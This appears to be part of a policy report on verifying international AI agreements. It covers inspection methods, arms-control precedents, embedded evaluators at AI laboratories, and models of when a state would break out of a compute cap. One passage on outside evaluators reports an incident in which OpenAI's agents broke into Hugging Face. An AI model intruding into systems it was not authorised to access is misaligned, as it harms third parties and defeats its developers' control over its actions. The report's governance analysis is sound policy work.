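Scher and Thiergart considered how governments might verify compliance with an AI agreement when a state is determined to cheat. The table gives their assessment of the main methods, including how ready they judged each to be in November 2024. The first row draws instead on Harack and colleagues.

| Method | What others learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | The broad scale of investment in data centres and power | In use |
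| Visits, chip counts and cameras | The number and location of declared chips, and inevitably something about the building | Usable at once |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially anything the staff know | Well-established in other fields |
| Limits on the links between groups of chips | That these chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Small changes to existing technology |
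| Measuring power use | The rough kind of work the chips are doing | Hard to make reliable against a state |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Testing a model inside sealed hardware | How the model performs on agreed tests | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |

Limiting the connections between groups of chips is among the more promising methods because inspectors need no access to the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough for answering users' questions, because text takes up little data, but not for a large training run, in which separate groups must keep exchanging huge sets of adjustments to the model.

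Suppose the group sends out a million words a second, at four bytes each, and its link can carry no more than that. Sending one full set of adjustments for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take almost six days over that link, and a training run may need many thousands of such exchanges. Engineers can compress the adjustments, so the limit would need a wide margin. The limit also would not stop the chips from running existing models that carry out AI research.

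Inspectors would have to look beyond the biggest sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could train one model across many small data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, and would be more likely to do so once an agreement made large sites risky. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for hidden buildings.

No verification method is good enough alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the methods into six layers, each of which should be able to check compliance from beginning to end. Several layers together are harder to evade unless they share a gap, as when three ways of checking declared chips all miss the chips in an undeclared warehouse.

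Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They assume that the inspected state can train models across scattered sites and that its military uses AI for secret work, so an easier case might take less time. If the effort began now, it would finish around the end of 2031. Until then, opening facilities early would mostly mean visits, cameras and interviews, the methods that expose the most.

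### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this exposure explains most failures of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they point out that fear of cheating is not enough to explain them, because a state can always prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access.

In their model, inspection must be likely enough to catch cheating that it deters the inspected state, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose inspectors must visit at least 60 of a country's 100 sites to deter cheating, but learn enough to plan an attack once they have visited 40. No number of visits meets both requirements. If a new sensor lets them visit up to 80 sites without learning that much, any number from 60 to 80 meets both.

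If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm. But they assume that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can react, and automated research may allow much more.

They test the argument on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

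- **Iraq, 1990 to 2003:** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.
- **Between the world wars:** The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted these because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.
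- **The Cold War:** A CIA report of 1951 observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Most later agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, and most of the evidence concerns what officials feared, so it cannot show how many other agreements failed for the same reason. But the Iraqi case exposes a weakness in the signaling argument. If a government would lose 12 from inspection instead of 8, it will refuse even if it has nothing to hide, because it loses only 10 if the agreement collapses. Its rival may then mistake it for a cheat. The Americans were wrong about Saddam's weapons, but they were right that he intended to restart his programmes once sanctions ended.

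Some features of AI make this trade-off milder. Large data centres are few and easy to spot, and private companies own many of them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites and in countries with a free press, where outsiders already know a good deal. This suggests that equal access would be riskier for China than for the United States.

Inspection is also harder because the same chips can serve a hospital, a bank and an air force, so an inspector who checks what they are computing may come across military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a further dilemma: states want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing its valuable civilian ones. This rules out a ban on all large data centres, even though a ban would be easier to verify.

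The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could come close by letting software check the work and report only whether it followed the rules. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would let inspectors detect more cheating before they learned anything dangerous.

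Such tools would protect the contents of a computation much better than they would protect the building. Someone would still have to go inside to confirm that the equipment is genuine and that no cable bypasses it. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether the state was complying. They add that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to exclude spies, whom the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep out.

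### Inspections under the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the exposure. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably count them.

In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to stealth technology and sensitive factories.

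The second round produced a narrower plan. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors checked the lists in the summer of 1988. American inspectors then lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans used a sensor at the gate that could tell them apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. Coe and Vaynman report that both governments understood some cheating might go undetected but thought the scheme was good enough.

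By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty provided for 13 years of inspections, which ended on 31 May 2001.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s and identified the missile as the 9M729. They said Russia had tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and over short distances from a mobile one. Russia denied any violation, put the missile's range at 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violations of its own. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container in Moscow, but American officials stayed away because a display could not prove the range. The United States left the treaty that August.

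The inspections probably would not have caught the missile even if they had continued, because they covered the sites and missiles that each side had declared in the 1980s, and a different Russian design bureau developed the 9M729. But inspectors who were still visiting Russia would have had a better chance of noticing something, and negotiators could have extended their rights to new sites.

The 13-year limit ended the inspections years before the alleged violation, so they were unavailable when they might have been most useful. Inspection rights in a deferred AI agreement, like the agreement itself, should therefore last well beyond the trigger.

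Even then, a government can shut the inspectors out. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of another nuclear treaty, New START, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

### Outside evaluators in AI laboratories

AI companies have begun to open their laboratories to evaluators they choose, but not to rival governments. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

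A researcher from METR and another from the nonprofit Redwood Research tested a closer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI could redact their public summary, and they had no right to disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

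The case for inspecting AI facilities early resembles the case for an early baseline. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this. The most detailed arrangements so far are METR's at Anthropic, which the company announced on 15 October, and Apollo Research's at OpenAI, which followed on 16 November.

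| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data, records and staff |
| **What the company can withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information, for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
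| **Control over findings** | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Right to object** | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Anthropic has therefore begun to carry out its commitment, while OpenAI has only partly matched it. Altman promised employee-like access, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the terms fall short but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

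OpenAI has signed agreements with three other evaluators: METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It describes these agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded work to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

The companies face the same trade-off as states. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, and that METR's team there cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons.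 Inspectors enforcing a training cap would need to see that information for every large run.

Publication rights also determine how much an evaluation reveals about the company. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A company with something to hide risks little more from such an evaluation than an honest one does, because it can block the report. It risks more if the evaluator can publish without approval, and inspection must create the same difference in risk between states if it is to distinguish the honest ones from those with something to hide.

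Inspectors may need more than access once AI does much of the work. Mother Jones reports that researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Inspectors deciding whether AI does half of a country's research will have far more records to examine, and they may need AI systems that both governments trust to read them.

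## Which devices hold when a state decides to break out

A government that has decided to break out has already weighed and accepted the penalties. It may expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run in the open, or hide its preparations for as long as it can. Either way, its success depends on finishing before others stop it or catch up.

### Four stages

1. The government secures enough chips. It can leave some off the register, smuggle them in, make its own or take back those it placed abroad.
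2. It frees the chips from outside control by shutting out inspectors, defeating locks or moving the work to a secret site.
3. It obtains the AI models it needs by decrypting them, stealing them or training them again.
4. It finishes the work before others respond.

Custody of chips, limits on production and supply cut-offs all act on the first stage, and they matter because data centres take time to build. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, which could power roughly a million H100s. The forbidden run in the earlier example needs a million chips for three months. A government would therefore need about 15 months if it had to build the site first, but three if the chips were already installed.

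Locks in the chips act on the second stage. Inspectors cannot stop a government at that stage, but they know when it shuts them out. Split keys act on the third stage by preventing a government from accessing its own deposited models. But TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report claiming that neither data centres nor AI laboratories can stop a state from stealing model weights. If that is right, a government could leave its own models locked up and steal its rival's.

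No device completes the fourth stage's work alone, because somebody has to respond.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of AI agreements into three tasks: keeping new chips under monitoring, finding hidden chips, and preventing people from using monitored chips to break the rules. The eight proposals they compare focus mostly on preventing violations at monitored sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as dangerous AI needs less computing power.

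### When a breakout pays

A penalty makes a breakout less attractive, a delay slows it down, and a warning lets others respond sooner. The following test, devised for this report as an illustration, compares these effects.

Let s be the government's chance of finishing before others respond, and K its loss if they stop it. As before, V is the gain from success and m is the penalty, which the government incurs whether or not it succeeds. Compared with complying, breaking out is worth s × V − (1 − s) × K − m on average. This is positive when s exceeds (K + m)/(V + K).

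| Case | V | K | m | Breakout pays if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Without a penalty | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| With the same penalty and a prize ten times as large | 600 | 40 | 20 | 0.09 |

A penalty of 20 therefore makes a real difference at first, but very little if V has grown tenfold by the time the trigger is reached. The penalty would have to rise to 344 to restore the threshold of 0.6. Delay and warning lower s instead, but only if others are able and willing to act.

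A penalty also stops deterring a government that has already suffered it. If a custodian destroys the government's chips on the first day of the breakout, the government has lost the 20 whether or not it turns back. It will then carry on if its chance of success is above 0.4, whereas it would need a chance above 0.6 if it could still save the chips by stopping. This is another reason for a custodian to suspend access first and destroy the chips later.

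*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a mutual pause in AI development in which both countries pay for monitoring and each can resume development if it catches the other advancing in secret. With Gan's illustrative values, a country that advances in secret gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country responds in time. If there is no separate penalty, a secret advance is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent, which matches Gan's result.

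A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter a secret advance in that example, though a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. If the gain were ten times larger, deterrence would require an 82 per cent chance of detection. Monitoring would then have to uncover a secret advance in about seven months on average, but neither country would pay for monitoring that took less than 18 months on average.

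Aarne and Petrie give the formula behind the three stability conditions for agreements based on flexHEGs. A state gains by breaking out if U × (1 − p) × w is more than 1, where U is the value of winning the race relative to cooperating, p is the chance of catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. In this formula, a state that loses the race gets nothing. With p at 10 per cent, raising U from 1.5 to 10 lowers the required w from 74 to 11 per cent.

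They also say that cooperation is stable, whatever the chance of winning, once p exceeds 1/U, but their inequality requires p to exceed 1 − 1/U. If the prize is worth ten times as much as cooperation, the danger of catastrophe must exceed 90 per cent, not 10, before fear alone deters a state that is sure to win.

### How long others would have

Estimates of AI breakout time come from scenarios rather than measurements. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which a country six months behind the leader would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the country makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes.

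The table shows how long the follower would need if it broke out at different points in a mutual pause.

| Time since the pause began | Follower with less computing power | Follower with as much computing power as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

Neither country's models improve during the pause, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a breakout that starts later takes less time. A leader that needed six months to respond would be safe from the weaker follower until late in the second year, but never from the equal follower. Inspectors who compared only the two countries' models would miss the growing danger, because the gap between the models would stay the same.

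Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, which is close to the trigger considered here, so the count of months would start at about the time a deferred cap came into force. With Gan's values, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. If restarting development after an alarm took two months, that date would come earlier, at month 10.9. If monitoring cost half as much and a restart took no time, it would come later, at month 31.8.

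The starting figures may be too generous. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But limits on chip production would lengthen Gan's timeline.

Overtaking the leader may also matter less than the model assumes. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before resuming. The follower overtakes the leader but then has no one to learn from, so the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

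*AI breakout time* proposes setting a cap on AI so that breaking out would take long enough for others to catch the violator, as negotiators did with Iran's nuclear programme. If others need six months to respond and want six months to spare, the cap should leave a breakout time of 12 months. This is a sensible way to set a cap, but with a deferred commitment, governments would have to keep tightening it as chips accumulated and research methods improved.

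A secret project may not need to hurry. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assumes that hidden training under an agreement could usefully last up to 740 days, compared with about four and a half months in today's unregulated industry. Over 740 days, about 123,000 chips could finish the forbidden run in the earlier example.

### Finding hidden chips

Whether others could find that many chips depends largely on where the government kept them. The best evidence on satellite detection comes from a program that searches images for data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment, but a facility with 100 H100s fits into a shipping container, and its cooling units look like those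 on ordinary commercial buildings.

That is a single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat deliberate concealment separately. The table combines their findings with the time each hidden stock would need for the forbidden run, assuming all chips are as fast as those in the example.

| Hidden chips | What others could expect to find | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Satellites would probably find an open site but could miss a concealed one | 25 years |
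| 100,000 | Concealment would be difficult, but others could not rule it out | 2.5 years |
| 300,000 | About 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, which a thorough search might miss | 10 months |
| 1 million | Roughly the number, worldwide, whose owners public records may not reveal | 3 months |

The 1.5 per cent comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese agreement. Plan A is close to a deferred commitment, since the two countries would sign in 2029 and pause in 2035. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, so about 300,000 would remain untracked. These would probably belong to many owners rather than to one government.

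A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s for a secret project, before allowing for detection. The estimate presumably refers to a later date, when the world has more chips. That much computing power would finish the example run in two months, so even a small percentage of missing chips could be dangerous once the world's total was large enough.

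Construction is often easier to detect than operation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues this about undersea sites, and says that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier way to cheat. Watching deliveries and building work before the trigger may therefore be more useful than searching for finished sites afterwards.

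Governments still have to decide how many missing chips they can accept. War on the Rocks compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, not a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

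A government could also break out openly, using all the large data centres on its own territory as well as any hidden chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize Plan A, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Other governments would notice an open breakout at once, but they would have far less time to respond than if the state used only hidden chips.

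### The devices compared

| Device | Signal or constraint | Loss on breach | Delay | Warning | What defeats it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Weak constraint | Votes and reputation | None | None | Voters who welcome the breach | Usable now |
| Statute or treaty | Constraint | Usually small | The notice period, if the state respects it | A public debate or formal notice | A government that ignores it | Usable now |
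| Automatic sanctions | Constraint | Trade or technology | Little | None | A larger prize, or states that refuse to enforce them | Nuclear precedent, but no AI version |
| Chips held abroad | Constraint | The deposited chips | Weeks to months, depending on the share abroad | An attempt to recover them | Enough chips at home, or a timid host | Existing chips would do, but the arrangement is new |
| Model weights under split keys | Constraint | The deposited model | The time needed to train another | A demand for the keys | A secret copy or a stolen model | Not yet secure against states |
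| Mutual dependence | Constraint | Supplies and trade | Slow for installed chips | Unusual stockpiling | Stocks and substitutes | Exists, but both sides use it in other disputes |
| Chips that report | Constraint only if others respond | None by itself | None | Missing or suspicious reports | Unregistered chips | Some parts exist |
| Chips that enforce a cap | Constraint | The use of chips for large runs | The time needed to unlock or replace them | Broken seals | A flaw that unlocks every chip | Years away |
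| Early inspection | Signal, if exposure hurts cheats more | Access to the other side's sites | None by itself | Missing chips, missing staff or expelled inspectors | Secret sites | Visits now, privacy-preserving checks in about five years |

Most devices that governments could use today penalize a breakout or warn of it. Holding chips abroad could also delay a breakout substantially without new technology. The main obstacle is political, because the government has to give up enough chips to slow itself down. A lock could cause a longer delay without moving any chips, but nobody has yet shown that one would withstand a determined state.

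### Combining delay and warning

In the earlier example, a breakout took four months and the response took six. Suppose now that the response could take anywhere from two to ten months, with every length equally likely. The table shows the government's chance of finishing first.

| Safeguards | Time needed for breakout | Time before others respond | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 to 10 months | 75% |
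| Two months' delay | 6 months | 2 to 10 months | 50% |
| Two months' earlier warning | 4 months | 0 to 8 months | 50% |
| Both | 6 months | 0 to 8 months | 25% |

Without either safeguard, breakout is worthwhile for the state even with the penalty of 20, because 75 per cent is above the threshold of 60. One safeguard is enough to change that only if the penalty is in place, while both together are enough even without it.

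If the value of the prize, V, grows to 600, a 25 per cent chance of winning it is tempting again. The governments could deter a breakout by raising the penalty from 20 to more than 120, or by lengthening the delay from two months to three and a half. The longer delay would probably be more reliable, because the governments wouldn't have to guess what the prize will be worth.

These figures assume that others always act. If there is only an even chance they do, the government's chance of success with both safeguards in place rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent, and breakout becomes worthwhile despite the penalty of 20. Others might hesitate if they depend on the violator, as European states did when they depended on Russian gas.

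Fear of a renewed race could have the same effect. In one version of Gan's model, an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to resume development deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Governments therefore need to prepare a response they would be willing to carry out, which may be something less dangerous than a race.

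Dependence can also make a response last longer. The report described by TIME warns that China could delay the parts needed to repair American data centres after an attack. This would barely slow a working data centre, but it could keep a damaged one out of use. The prediction covers only one side, and Beijing would have to forgo the revenue from those sales.

Satellites and whistleblowers can also complement each other as sources of warning. A government can avoid detection by satellite by dividing a training run among many small sites, but more people then know about it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a case that would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a whistleblower, the chance of at least one would be about 86 per cent.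 That chance would be lower in a country that punishes informers severely.

### When devices fail together

Two safeguards are less useful together if the same trick defeats both. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a secret project. If their chances are independent, at least one will find it 84 per cent of the time. But if both rely on the same register, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the government has kept the project's chips off that register, each may still have a 60 per cent chance overall, but at least one will find the project only about 69 per cent of the time.

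Chips held abroad, locks and inspections could all fail if a state's chips were miscounted, because governments would probably base all three on the same count. An agreement would be safer if some checks, such as interviews with former staff or records of electricity use, did not depend on that count.

A lock can also hold back the wrong country. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one state secretly finds a way around the lock, its rival's chips will still be restricted. In the earlier example, others needed four months to act after they noticed a breach. If they had to spend another three months unlocking their own chips, the lock would have delayed their response without delaying the breakout. The cheating state could increase its advantage by refusing to sign updates that the other side's chips need.

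Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable than one that relies on locks. If one side cheats, the other can quickly stop complying too. They would prefer locks if a short breach could give a state a decisive advantage, but they doubt that a state could gain one within hours.

The argument depends on a quick response. Detecting a breach within hours is little help if the breakout takes four months and governments need that long to act. A possible compromise is to let neutral states release the compliant side's chips once they confirm a breach. A cheating state might falsely accuse the other side to get its own chips released, so the neutral states would need their own evidence.

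Restrictions on how chips are used can also let a state build up computing power for a breakout. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan adds "dry tinder", extra chips that states could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed. Suppose a country has five million chips when a cap on their use begins and 20 million two years later. If every safeguard then fails at once, it can finish the forbidden run in about four and a half days instead of 18. Limiting the number of chips as well as their use would reduce this danger but leave fewer chips for hospitals, businesses and safety research.

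### Devices that nobody can undo

The hardest devices to defeat may also be the hardest to correct. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival broke out, and an unbreakable rule would cut the chance of a breakout from 10 to 2 per cent. The rule would reduce the country's expected loss by 8. But if there is a 25 per cent chance that the rule is badly designed, and a bad rule would cause a loss of 40 because nobody could change it, the expected loss from bad design is 10, so the country would be better off without the rule.

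If both governments can release the lock together, the chance of a breakout rises to 4 per cent, so the lock prevents an expected loss of only 6. But they can also correct a bad rule before the loss from it exceeds 8, which reduces the expected loss from bad rules to 2. The weaker lock is therefore better, unless one government keeps a bad rule in force because it hurts its rival more.

A permanent cap could also become too loose. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, after three years a training run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at signing. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet" that lets rules become only more permissive. It would protect chip owners from abusive new rules, but it would also prevent governments from tightening a cap that had stopped working.

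Chips wear out, so even a permanent lock in today's chips would eventually disappear if manufacturers stopped installing it. A fixed end date would limit the harm from a bad rule sooner than waiting for the chips to wear out. It could also make a late breakout less attractive, because a government that needs five months to break out gains little if everyone else will resume development in four. But an end date offers no protection after it passes, when the danger may be greater.
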